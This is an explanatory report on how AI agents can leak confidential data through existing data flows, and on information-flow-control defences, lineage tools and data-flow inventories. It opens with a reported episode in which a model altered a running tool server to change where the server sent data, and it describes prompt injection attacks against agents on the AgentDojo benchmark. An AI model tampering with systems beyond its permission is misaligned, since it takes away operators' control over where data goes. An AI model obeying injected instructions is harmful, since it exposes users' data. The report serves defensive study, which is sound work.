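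Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one episode involving an existing outbound connection. The model altered a running tool server to try to change the outside address the server sent data to. This tampering is a different problem from an agent's ordinary notes travelling along a connection the agent has never touched. The episode suggests that a defender should check whether an agent can change a data flow's settings as well as what it can write into the flow.

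The ordinary-looking logs mentioned earlier may partly explain why nobody has published a case with a scheduled job, a webhook or a backup. A company that found such a leak in its own systems might also have no duty to announce it. Researchers tend to study leaks that they can measure easily. Naik and colleagues could check whether the right numbers had arrived at an email address, but to study a weekly extract they would have had to imitate several company systems and wait for the jobs to run. Security firms look for product flaws that they can report to a software maker, which excludes a nightly job that copies tickets as its owner intended.

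Such leaks may also be rare or do little harm. The recipient is often a vendor under contract with no interest in one customer's bank account number, and many extracts leave out free text. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence for the individual steps is much better. In the joint evaluation, agents gave data to the wrong readers with no attacker involved, and the software makers' own documentation shows that jobs and webhooks copy whatever text their settings select. This is enough to conclude that a leak through an existing flow can happen with ordinary software and an ordinary mistake, but not to tell how often it happens. A fairly simple experiment would help answer that. Researchers could add a nightly job and a pretend vendor to a test environment like the institutes', fill it with invented customers, and check what the vendor receives.

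## Tracking data through an agent and beyond its tool calls

Suppose the bank account number in a customer record had a label listing who may read it. Before the support agent added a note to a ticket, a program could check that everyone who can read the ticket is on that list, and block the note if not. Since 2025 several research groups have built agents that work roughly like this. Their main difficulty is that the number passes through a language model between the record and the note.

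### Why labels are hard to keep

When ordinary software copies a value from one place in memory to another, a tracking tool can copy the value's label as well. A language model takes in everything the agent has read as one long text and produces new text, and the output doesn't show which earlier passage led to which words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three classes of flow that a tracker has to handle.

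In explicit content propagation, the content reaches the output, possibly reworded. The support agent might read "refund returned, account closed by bank" in a customer record and write a note saying that the customer is having trouble with their bank. A search for the original wording would miss the note, even though it reveals much the same fact.

In implicit control influence, the data changes what the agent does without appearing in what it writes. If a customer record contains a fraud warning and the agent therefore assigns the ticket to the fraud team, anyone who can see the assignment can guess that the record contains a warning.

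In asynchronous provenance reuse, the agent saves the data and uses it in a later session. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and puts it in a report three days later. A tracker that keeps its labels only while a session runs has lost them by then.

Applying Denning's covering rule to everything the model has read handles rewording, but it also restricts a lot of harmless text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a more permissive method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for the messages that influenced an answer. The model then answers again using only those messages, and the new answer takes only their labels.

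### Hiding data from the model that plans

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system that keeps the covering rule but is designed to withhold restricted data from the model. Each piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines data from two sources, only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if support and finance may read a customer record, and support and the contractor may read a ticket, only support may read a summary of the two.

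When the support agent looks up a customer, FIDES compares the labels on the result with the label on everything the planner (the model that chooses the next step) has seen. If the result is more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a second model, which has no tools, about the contents. It can also open the variable, but then its whole conversation takes the stricter label. Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy for that tool.

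The second model's answer normally inherits the labels of whatever it read. FIDES can also restrict the answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, since it carries only one bit of information. The support agent could determine this way that a refund is due without its planner ever receiving the account number, so it couldn't copy the number into a note by mistake.

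For a tool that sends data somewhere, let S be the set of people who may read the data and R the set of people who can read the destination. The confidentiality policy permits the call only if

R ⊆ S,

so everyone at the destination has to be entitled to the data. A separate policy permits actions with consequences only if untrusted text has not influenced them.

These checks enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. They would therefore not stop the assignment to the fraud team. The researchers considered requiring noninterference instead, but concluded that it would effectively forbid the agent from writing anything public once it had read anything secret.

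FIDES was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. Against an agent with no policy checks, 152 prompt injections succeeded. With the checks on, none did, whether or not the agent also hid data in variables. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
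| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make an agent do.

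In this test, FIDES created variables only to hide untrusted data, not confidential data. The figures therefore measure protection against hostile instructions and give little idea of how often hiding confidential data would prevent a mistaken disclosure.

Prudentia, a later agent built on FIDES, tells its planner the policies so that it can plan around them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Prudentia with the model o3-mini completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels that asked before every consequential action. Prudentia can also ask its user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The researchers decided against a similar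 option for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

Their policy for tools that send data permits a call if every recipient may read the data, or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The second condition assumes that an agent free of outside influence is doing what its user wants. An agent that picks the wrong recipient by mistake could still meet it, and Kolluri and colleagues say they don't address such errors. A company worried about these mistakes would have to require the first condition for every call.

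### Values that carry their sources and readers

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step requires understanding text, such as finding an email address in a message, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. A hostile message may cause that model to return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

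Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Each tool has a policy, a small Python function that checks these records just before the tool runs and allows or blocks the call. For example, the policy for adding a ticket note could block any text that some reader of the ticket isn't allowed to see.

The plan can contain branches, but the planner has to write them before it sees any tickets. That probably suits routine refunds better than unusual complaints. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. They don't name the model used, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for FIDES.

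CaMeL checks one call at a time, so a plan can run partway before reaching a step the policy forbids. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. Their software works out the possible orders of the plan's steps and checks them against rules, such as never sending money to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the offending sequence and can try to repair the plan. To keep the analysis finite, the software treats every loop as able to stop or continue after any round, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

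### Keeping labels from one request to the next

An agent with memory must keep the labels on its data for as long as it keeps the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If someone has tampered with the payment details, the agent still needs the label on Tuesday to identify them as coming from an untrusted document.

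SPA, published in August 2026, calls its planner once per request to write a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker then calculates the label of every value in the plan. If a step runs only because of something in a customer record, the checker also gives that step the record's label, so SPA can catch the assignment to the fraud team that FIDES would miss. SPA then either rejects the plan or runs it exactly as written.

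Afterwards, SPA saves each result with its label. When the next request arrives, the planner sees a description of the saved result, such as "invoice details", but not the contents. If the new plan uses the result, the result keeps its old label.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version they made by splitting its tasks into several requests. They ran 949 attacks in each, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano.

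| Test | Labels | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Planning before reading had already stopped nearly every attack. In the single-request test, turning the labels on stopped the remaining four but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The labels might be more useful against attacks designed to lie dormant in memory, but Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test barely covered these.

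Most of the lost tasks failed because the checker blocked untrusted data from influencing an important action. A company concerned only with disclosure might drop that rule and complete more tasks. The published comparison turns both kinds of label on or off together, so it doesn't show how many more.

### Checking release outside the model

An outsider can sometimes get an agent to disclose information by making the request look like ordinary work. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue that instructions to the agent are a weak defence, because the model can follow them only if it recognizes that a request is for private data. Their system, FlowSeal, published in September 2026, puts the check in software that every tool call passes through.

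The data owner first registers each sensitive record and the people who may receive it, or software takes these details from existing access lists. When the agent reads something, FlowSeal notes which registered records it contained. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal classifies the destination as trusted, untrusted or unknown. It allows everything to trusted destinations and blocks everything to untrusted ones. For an unknown destination, it sends the proposed text and the protected records to a separate model, which outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't send it arguments directly.

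Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorized destination unless the separate model wrongly passes it. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best instruction-based defence. In one test, when the researchers turned off the software check and left only the instructions, leakage rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, nothing leaked, compared with 34.7% under a defence that advised the agent but couldn't block it.

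FlowSeal did much worse when disclosure was the right outcome. In tests where the owner would consent if asked, it delivered the requested data only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues found that the agent asked for consent less often under FlowSeal. This would be a noticeable problem for a support desk that shares details with contractors every day.

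They also write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model, but the FIDES researchers themselves describe checks in program code. No test has compared the two systems, because the published FIDES code wasn't compatible with the benchmark.

### Auditing what an agent has done

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, searches the log of a finished run for data that travelled from a source, such as a web page or an email, to a sink, such as a tool that sends mail. It doesn't block anything.

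NeuroTaint builds a graph from the log, linking each source to the later steps that could have used it. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it and restores the label on retrieval, even in another session. At each sink, it first looks for content from the source, using exact markers, shared wording and similarity of meaning. If it finds none, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. This last test is meant to catch implicit control influence.

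Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 frameworks for building agents. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow. Precision (P) is the share of reported flows that were real, and recall (R) is the share of real flows that the tool reported. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

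FIDES did hardly better than a coin toss, which would score about 0.5 on all three measures. But FIDES is designed to stop calls as they happen, and Cai and colleagues used it here as a detector that treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. Many of their scenarios include a path like this that carries nothing sensitive, and FIDES raised 106 false alarms, against 16 for NeuroTaint.

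The same researchers built NeuroTaint and the benchmark, and they designed the benchmark around the three classes of flow that the tool looks for. They say they knew of no existing benchmark that labelled such flows, and they fixed the labels before comparing the tools. The tools scored almost the same on two older benchmarks by other groups, which label unsafe actions instead of flows. NeuroTaint's large lead therefore needs to be confirmed on scenarios written by other researchers.

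Its recall also fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Cai and colleagues think the stronger model often refused to carry out the flow, so there was nothing to detect. If so, the lower recall partly reflects better behaviour by the agent.

An audit after the event can still help the support company. NeuroTaint averaged a quarter of a second per run. If the company listed customer records as a source and ticket notes as a sink, an evening audit could find the account number in the agent's note, and someone could delete it before the nightly job. By then, though, the webhook would already have posted the note to the chat channel.

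### The label stops at the ticket

Suppose the company had installed any of these systems before the agent wrote that note. Suppose also that the account number's label permits support and finance staff to read it, and that the company has told the system that support staff read tickets. R is then a subset of S, so FIDES lets the note through, as does a CaMeL policy that makes the same comparison. SPA allows the note if the company has cleared the ticket tool for payment data. If FlowSeal has the ticket system on its trusted list, it doesn't examine the text. NeuroTaint might report the flow, but a reviewer who sees that the number went from one internal system to another may well dismiss the report.

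All these decisions are correct for the ticket system, which is the only destination in the tool call. The text then goes into the ticket, usually without its label. The formal model behind FIDES does label the places that tools write to, so another of the agent's tools would pick up the label when it read the ticket. But the nightly job isn't one of the agent's tools, and FIDES doesn't run when the job does. SPA keeps labels in its own store. If the agent later reads the note back from the ticket system, SPA uses the label the company has set for that tool's results, whatever the note contains.

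For a label to protect the number all the way to the vendor, the contractor and the storage company, every system along the way would have to do some work:

| Step | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| The agent adds a note | Send the label with the text, and store both in the ticket |
| Nightly job | Copy the label as well as the note |
| Warehouse | Combine labels whenever a query combines tickets |
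| Weekly extract | Compare each label with what the vendor may receive |
| Webhook | Compare the label with everyone in the channel, including guests |
| Backup | Store the labels and restore them with the data |

A nightly job that selects its columns by name would drop the label unless somebody added the new column to the selection. The warehouse would then hold the text without its label, and the weekly job would have no label to check.

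The company could instead change what it tells the agent's system about tickets, so that R includes everyone whom ticket text can reach in the flow graph. R would then also include the vendor, the contractor and the storage company, so the comparison would fail and FIDES would stop the note before the agent writes it. The scheduled jobs would not have to change. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would also stop many harmless notes unless the planner kept customer records hidden in variables. It also requires a complete flow graph. If nobody has recorded the guest in the chat channel, R is too small and the comparison can pass when it should fail.

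### Moving the check into the database

An organization could also enforce the rules where its data is stored. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that databases support Data Flow Control. An administrator writes a rule about how data may be combined or released, and the database applies it to every query, whether from an agent, an employee or a scheduled job. The same rule would then apply to the nightly job and the support agent.

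Their first version, FlowGuard, reasons about which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. It writes this as a formula in which × means that the query joined two rows and + means that it merged several into one. If a report counts two tickets, t₁ and t₂, from the same customer, c, the formula for that line of the report is

t₁ × c + t₂ × c.

A database may run the same query in a different order, which would give c × (t₁ + t₂). FlowGuard defines its rules on the expanded form, so the result doesn't depend on the execution order.

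A rule specifies the tables it covers, a condition on the contributing rows, and whether a violation stops the whole query or only removes the offending rows. One rule, for example, removes any line based on fewer than three people when a member of the public runs the query. Another, which Summers and colleagues designed to defend against prompt injection, adds a "sanitized" column to every table. Text from users and agents starts as unsanitized, and no query returns a row based on that text until a check approves it.

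The support company could adapt that rule for its nightly job. New notes would be marked unchecked, and the job's account would receive only tickets whose notes had been searched and found free of payment details. Since FlowGuard removes whole rows, an unchecked note would keep its entire ticket out of the warehouse, and the finance team's figures would be incomplete. The company could avoid this by storing notes in a separate table.

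Recording the full history of every result can slow a database down by orders of magnitude. FlowGuard instead adds only the necessary check to each query and then runs it normally. In early tests on standard queries with one simple rule, most queries took about as long as without the rule, and some ran faster because the rule discarded rows. Summers and colleagues expect that large organizations might have thousands of rules, but they haven't yet shown that FlowGuard stays fast with so many.

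FlowGuard checks each query separately, so it can miss a series of queries that break a rule only in combination, for example when one job copies notes into a temporary table and another reads them from there. Summers and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the warehouse is a separate database, it needs its own rules, and the job has to copy the "sanitized" column so those rules can use it.

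Some copies also leave the database in ways that a rule on queries can't distinguish or doesn't cover. The ticket system may fetch a note under the same account whether it will show the note to an employee or post it through a webhook, and the two queries would look alike. A snapshot copies the stored data without running a query. The database can't control what happens to the vendor's file after the weekly job writes it. If the company rents its ticket system as an online service, it probably can't add rules to that system's database.

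Summers and colleagues want to extend the approach to other tools, but each kind of system records activity differently. Databases record rows, operating systems record processes and networks record packets, and nobody has a good way to combine these records to trace where a piece of data went. Summers and colleagues suggest that each tool could come with a declaration of its data flows and the rules it can enforce. Until ticket systems, chat services and backup software have such declarations, a company has to find and record those flows itself.

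## Why data-flow inventories are hard to build

The support company's flow graph was easy to draw because the company is fictional and all its flows are known. A real company has to find its data flows before it can record them in a data-flow inventory. The inventory can omit a flow that exists (a missing edge) or include one that doesn't exist or carries nothing sensitive (a false edge).

### What an entry should record

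To work out whether an agent's text can travel along a flow, and how to stop it, a defender needs seven pieces of information. The support company's entry for the weekly extract might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Ticket table in the data warehouse |
| Destination | A folder at the analytics vendor, open to the vendor's staff |
| Fields | Ticket number, product, date opened, date closed |
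| Trigger | Every Friday at 6 a.m. |
| Account | The extract job's service account, which can read the whole warehouse |
| Owner | Finance data team |
| Last confirmed | 3 November 2026, from the job's settings |

The source and destination are enough to draw an arrow, but the entry also has to list the people who can read the destination. An entry that said only "chat channel" would leave out the contractor. The fields show whether the flow can carry the agent's notes, and the trigger shows how long the company has to remove a mistake. An administrator who wants to stop the flow needs to know which account to restrict, and the owner can explain what would break.

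Each entry has a date because an outdated entry looks the same as a current one. If a colleague adds the notes column to the extract on 4 November, the entry will still list only four harmless fields. Recording how someone confirmed the entry also helps, since the owner's memory may not match the job's settings.

### What the law and NIST require

Many organizations already keep records that overlap with this list. Article 30 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a written record of how an organization processes personal data. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers exchanges with other systems (CA-3) and a system's internal connections (CA-9).

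| Item | GDPR Article 30 | NIST CA-3 and CA-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | No | Yes, as one end of a connection |
| Destination | Categories of recipients, and any countries outside the EU | Yes, as the other end |
| Fields | Categories of personal data | The nature or impact level of the information |
| Trigger | No | No |
| Account | No | No |
| Owner | The organization's contact details | Each side's responsibilities, for outside exchanges |
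| Last confirmed | No | Reviews at intervals the organization chooses |

An Article 30 record is organized by the purposes of processing rather than the movement of data. The support company could write one entry for customer support, listing customers' contact and payment details and "IT and analytics providers" as recipients. That entry would probably be acceptable, and it would help a regulator who wants to know why the company holds the data, but it wouldn't mention the nightly job.

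The NIST controls come closer, but they apply at the level of connections between systems. Once the company has approved file transfers to the vendor, a second extract with different columns can use the same connection. Under an optional addition to CA-3, organizations also identify "transitive" exchanges, in which a connected system passes information on to another. This is nearly the search described earlier for the support company. But NIST doesn't include the addition in any of its standard baselines, the sets of controls it recommends as a starting point, so an organization can meet its baseline without looking past the first connection.

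Requiring a field also doesn't ensure that it gets filled in. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 77,092 software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a piece of software. Under US minimum requirements, these must state which components depend on which, but 52.9% included no dependency information. Excluding one automated project that produced almost half of the files, the share was 42.3%. The tool that generated a file was a good predictor of whether it included dependencies, since some tools nearly always listed them and others never did. One of the two common formats also has a way to declare whether an inventory is complete, but only 0.1% of the files in that format used it. Because programs write these inventories, the figures are weak evidence of how well a person would fill in a form. They do suggest that a reader should know how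 an inventory was compiled before taking a blank to mean that there is nothing to report.

### Asking people

Interviews are a sensible place to start. The finance team can explain why it wants the weekly figures, and someone may mention emailing a spreadsheet to the accountants every month, which no list of scheduled jobs would include. But people describe the flows they remember, and most know only one step of a chain, so the owner of a nightly job may never have heard of the vendor that eventually receives the data.

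Facebook had this problem on a very large scale. In 2021, privacy engineers on its advertising team wrote an internal document, which the technology news site Motherboard obtained and reported on in April 2022. The engineers compared the company's user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. They wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise to keep particular data from a particular use.

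The engineers were arguing for a change of approach, so they had reason to emphasize the problem. Facebook replied that the document left out its extensive controls and didn't show that the company was breaking privacy law. But its representatives also told Motherboard that the company did not have technical control over every piece of data and still relied on people to work out where data could go.

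The Intercept (2022) reported that at a court hearing in March 2022, a court-appointed expert asked two experienced Facebook engineers what personal data some 55 internal systems might hold. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, didn't believe any single person could answer, and thought it would take "a significant team effort". He said diagrams of the data passing through the systems were rare because engineers often treated the code as its own documentation.

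Meta's spokesperson said it was no surprise that one engineer couldn't know where all user data was stored. That is fair, since a dataset described in *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) lists 18,500 active services at Meta, more than anyone could remember. A company with 30 systems may do much better by interviewing staff, but it will still have to ask someone about each step and combine the answers.

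### Reading settings and code

A configuration export is a list of a product's settings. The ticket system's export could include its webhooks and notification rules, and the warehouse's could include its scheduled jobs and their accounts. Collecting these exports takes little effort and turns up flows that everyone has forgotten. But they don't show whether anyone still uses the result, and they cover only products the company knows it has. If the vendor schedules its own query against the warehouse, the schedule appears in the vendor's settings, not in the warehouse's export.

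Code analysis works out where data can go by examining a program without running it, so it can find an export that runs only at the end of the year. It struggles when the program looks up where to send data in a settings file or database each time it runs, and the company usually can't analyse a vendor's code. It can also report flows from code that never runs, which would become false edges.

### Watching the data move

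A query log records each query to a database and the account that made it, so it shows any job that queries the warehouse, including one the vendor set up. But it often doesn't show where the data goes next, because a program that reads tickets from the database may write them to a file elsewhere. The log may not record a snapshot at all.

Network logs show which machines connect to which addresses, so they can reveal a transfer that no settings page lists. If the traffic is encrypted, the logs don't show what the transfer contained. The addresses may not identify the programs involved either. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) explains that routers and cloud gateways often replace the addresses on traffic, so each side sees the other's gateway instead of the program behind it. The paper's tool, Ripple, addresses this by adding a tag to a connection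 and looking for it at the far end. That works only where both ends run the tool, and a vendor is unlikely to install it for a customer. The company's network logs also miss flows that never cross its network. If the ticket system and the chat service are both rented online, the webhook travels directly from one provider to the other.

Methods that watch traffic also miss any data flow that doesn't run while they are watching. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that mapped a test system of 20 services from three minutes of network activity. The researchers had built the system themselves and kept every part of it busy, and they say they have no evidence about paths that run rarely. If the support company watched its traffic for one random day, it would have a one in seven chance of catching the weekly extract, and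 it would have to watch for a year to be sure of catching a yearly export.

Request tracing gives each incoming request an identifier that services pass along as they handle it, which lets a tool join the steps into a path. The paths found can still depend on when the traces are collected. In *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025), graphs built from traces of the same demonstration system had between 22 and 30 connections, depending on the run. One reason the paper gives for preferring traces to documentation is that documentation can miss background jobs, but a trace may also end before such a job begins. The trace of the agent's note would normally end in the ticket system, and the nightly job would start a new trace at 2 a.m.

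Data-lineage tools are meant to fill this gap by recording how data moves between stores. They usually depend on the jobs, or whatever runs them, to report what they did. Slack built a central lineage service that takes reports from Airflow, a program that schedules the overwhelming majority of the company's data jobs. That one connection covers most of the jobs, but a script that someone runs from their own machine would need another way to report what it did.

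### Meta's lineage system

Meta has since published several accounts of how it traces data, and they combine nearly all of these methods. The most detailed is *How Meta Discovers Data Flows via Lineage at Scale* (2025), which traces the religion a person enters in a Facebook Dating profile. Before Meta could trace any data, it had to list its data stores and code, record their structure and label what each field contained. It had millions of these assets, and the work took multiple years.

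For its websites, Meta combines code analysis with a tool called Privacy Probes, which samples live requests and compares the data that came in with what the system then stored or logged. If someone entered "Buddhist" and the same word turns up in a log, the tool records a flow with high confidence. If the system has turned a list of two religions into a count of two, the values don't match, and the tool puts the pair into a larger, noisier set for human reviewers. An agent that rewrites a customer record in its own words would presumably prevent a match in the same way.

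Meta logs the queries that run in its data warehouse and analyses them, along with each job's settings, down to individual columns. Some jobs do part of their work outside the query language and leave a record of reading or of writing, but not both. Meta matches the reads to the writes using job identifiers and other details of the run. *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (Meta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had a shared software library that marked related reads and writes with the same key, and had extended the tracing to requests sent to language models and to the data used for training them. In June 2026, *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) described a graph with billions of edges.

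Meta first asked each internal system's team to report its own data flows, and progress was slow. Shared libraries with built-in reporting worked better because any team that used one had its flows reported automatically. A much smaller company could do the same by giving staff one approved tool for scheduled jobs that adds each job to the inventory.

People still do much of the work. Developers review uncertain flows to decide which ones carry the data in question. Meta said in an earlier account of the same programme (Meta, 2024) that implementing and auditing a single complex privacy requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. It says its tools have since cut that effort by orders of magnitude.

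Labelling has become more automatic too. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) reports that fixed rules classify about 85% of the assets that come up, and a language model handles the rest. People still decide unclear policy questions, check rare sensitive categories and approve any rule that could weaken protection. Wrongly labelling a field as harmless leaves a gap in everything that relies on the label. Meta mentions a classifier that looked very accurate overall because it labelled almost everything non-sensitive, but it missed many examples of a rare sensitive category.

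Meta measures its coverage, but its account of the lineage system gives no figure, so it's hard to say how complete the result is. The methods also depend on Meta having written most of its own software. Meta can put a probe into its logging code, but the support company rents its ticket system and can see only what the provider chooses to export.

### How much the tools miss

No published study appears to measure how many data flows a company's inventory leaves out. Researchers have measured similar gaps in what programs find when they look for connections between software services or calls between functions.

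Schneider (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, ran eight tools meant to find connections between services. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) used request traces to group services that depend on one another. Two other studies examined call graphs, which show which functions in a program call which others. Sui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, compared call graphs of Java programs with what the programs did when they ran. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, made a similar comparison for Python programs and summarized earlier results, including the Python figure in this table.

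| Study | Method | Share of real connections found | Share of reported connections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Configuration files | 86% | 39% |
| Schneider | Keywords in source code | 83% | 92% |
| Schneider | Configuration files and source code | 51% | 98% |
| *Rebooting Microreboot* | Sampled request traces | 94% | Not given |
| Sui and colleagues | Analysis of Java code | 88% (median) | Not given |
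| Earlier study in Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski | Analysis of Python code | 49% | Not given |

The other five tools Schneider tested found almost nothing. Three ran without trouble but reported no connections, although two of these had worked on the examples in their makers' own papers. A user can't tell from an empty result whether such a tool missed the connections or the application has none. Schneider helped to create both the set of applications used for the test and the keyword tool, which had the best balance of the two measures.

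For Java, the median rose to 93.5% with the best available support for the language's dynamic features, but the analysis became much slower. One of the main sources of the remaining misses was calls that Java's own runtime system starts, for which the program contains no matching instruction. Similarly, nothing in the ticket system calls the nightly job, so someone could read all of the ticket system's code without learning that the job exists.

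A few missing edges can also hide a large part of a graph. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. The tool they tested marked 123 of its 134 functions as unreachable from the program's starting point, but 113 of those ran in their tests. Adding four missing edges made 50 of the 113 reachable in the graph. In a second program, the tool was wrong about 19 of the 24 functions it marked as unreachable. The researchers chose these two programs because existing graphs of them disagreed, so the error rates aren't typical.

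They also had call graphs that other researchers had drawn by hand, which took an average of ten hours per project. For the second program, the hand-drawn graph lacked 21 of the 87 direct calls observed in the tests. For asciinema, the hand-drawn graph and the tool both showed the same 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of those ran. Two methods can therefore give the same answer and both be wrong. If the support company's interviews and its configuration exports both omit a flow, that is only modest evidence that the flow doesn't exist.

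The comparison with a company's data flows is loose. A company's task is easier in some ways, because it has far fewer flows than a program has function calls, and somebody set up most of them on purpose and named them. It is harder in other ways, because the researchers had complete code, while a company's flows run through products it can't inspect. The researchers could also partly check their answers by running the programs. Duesing, Roth and colleagues (2024) point out that a full list of correct answers is generally unobtainable for real programs. A company has no such list either, so it can't count the flows it has missed. I expect a first inventory to miss at least a tenth of the flows, but these studies can't establish a figure.

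### How entries go out of date

An inventory becomes outdated as staff add flows and switch others off. Suppose a company has 200 flows, and its staff add three a month. If it reviews the inventory once a year, up to 36 flows will be missing just before the review, even if the previous review found every flow. Flows that staff have switched off since that review will remain in the inventory as false edges.

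Many changes to data flows aren't part of a project that would prompt someone to update a record. For example, a support manager might add a notification rule, or a colleague might invite a guest to a channel. A vendor can also change a data flow without any decision by the company, such as when a product update adds a field to an export or turns on a new sharing feature by default. An inventory entry copied from last year's settings would then be out of date.

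The owner's name also goes out of date. When the person who created a job leaves, the job keeps running, and the inventory still lists someone who is no longer there to answer questions. Their successor may know that the job exists but not why it includes the notes column, and will probably leave the job unchanged. Listing a team as the owner works better than listing a person, although teams also get reorganized.

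Meta's experience suggests that recording a flow when someone creates it works better than looking for it afterwards. For years the company classified data separately from developers' ordinary work. Late labels caused confusion and unnecessary work, according to *How Meta Understands Data at Scale* (2025), and Meta moved towards having developers describe data as they build a system. This helps with flows that developers build, but less with a rule that a support manager creates from a menu.

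### Agents that nobody registered

Employees also bring in software, now including AI agents, without telling the IT department. An unregistered agent can use its user's full access to read customer records and write to shared places, which adds unreviewed arrows to the flow graph. It can also write and schedule scripts, each of which may be a new data flow.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, a program that looks for such agents on Windows computers. It checks whether a running program is both connected to a known AI service and running commands. It combines this with evidence from settings, installed software and records of past activity. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge rather than blocking the agent. A company could use that notice to ask what the agent reads and where it writes.

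The researchers tested the detector on one computer with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, and ran each test five times. The detector found each agent in most of that agent's runs. It raised no false alarms about "behavioural twins", which are programs that act exactly like an agent but connect to a service that isn't AI. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The test was too small to give a detection rate for a real company.

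The detector's limits mostly involved timing. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated sites, and the detector could identify a connection to one of these services for only one to five minutes. A single scan had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that worked on and off. If scans run every hour and their chances are independent, eight scans would all miss such an agent only about 4% of the time. The detector would usually miss an agent that runs for only a few seconds, or one inside a Linux environment on the same computer. It doesn't cover agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud.

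Canale and Soulis also argue that unapproved software could grow exponentially, because some agents create further agents. This part of the paper is a model, not a measurement. If X is the number of unapproved tools and scripts in a given month, the number in the next month is

(1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA.

Here δ is the share of tools the company retires each month, φ is the share of tools that are agents, and σ is the number of new tools each of those agents creates per month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of tools each of them adds. If σφ is larger than δ, the total number of tools grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

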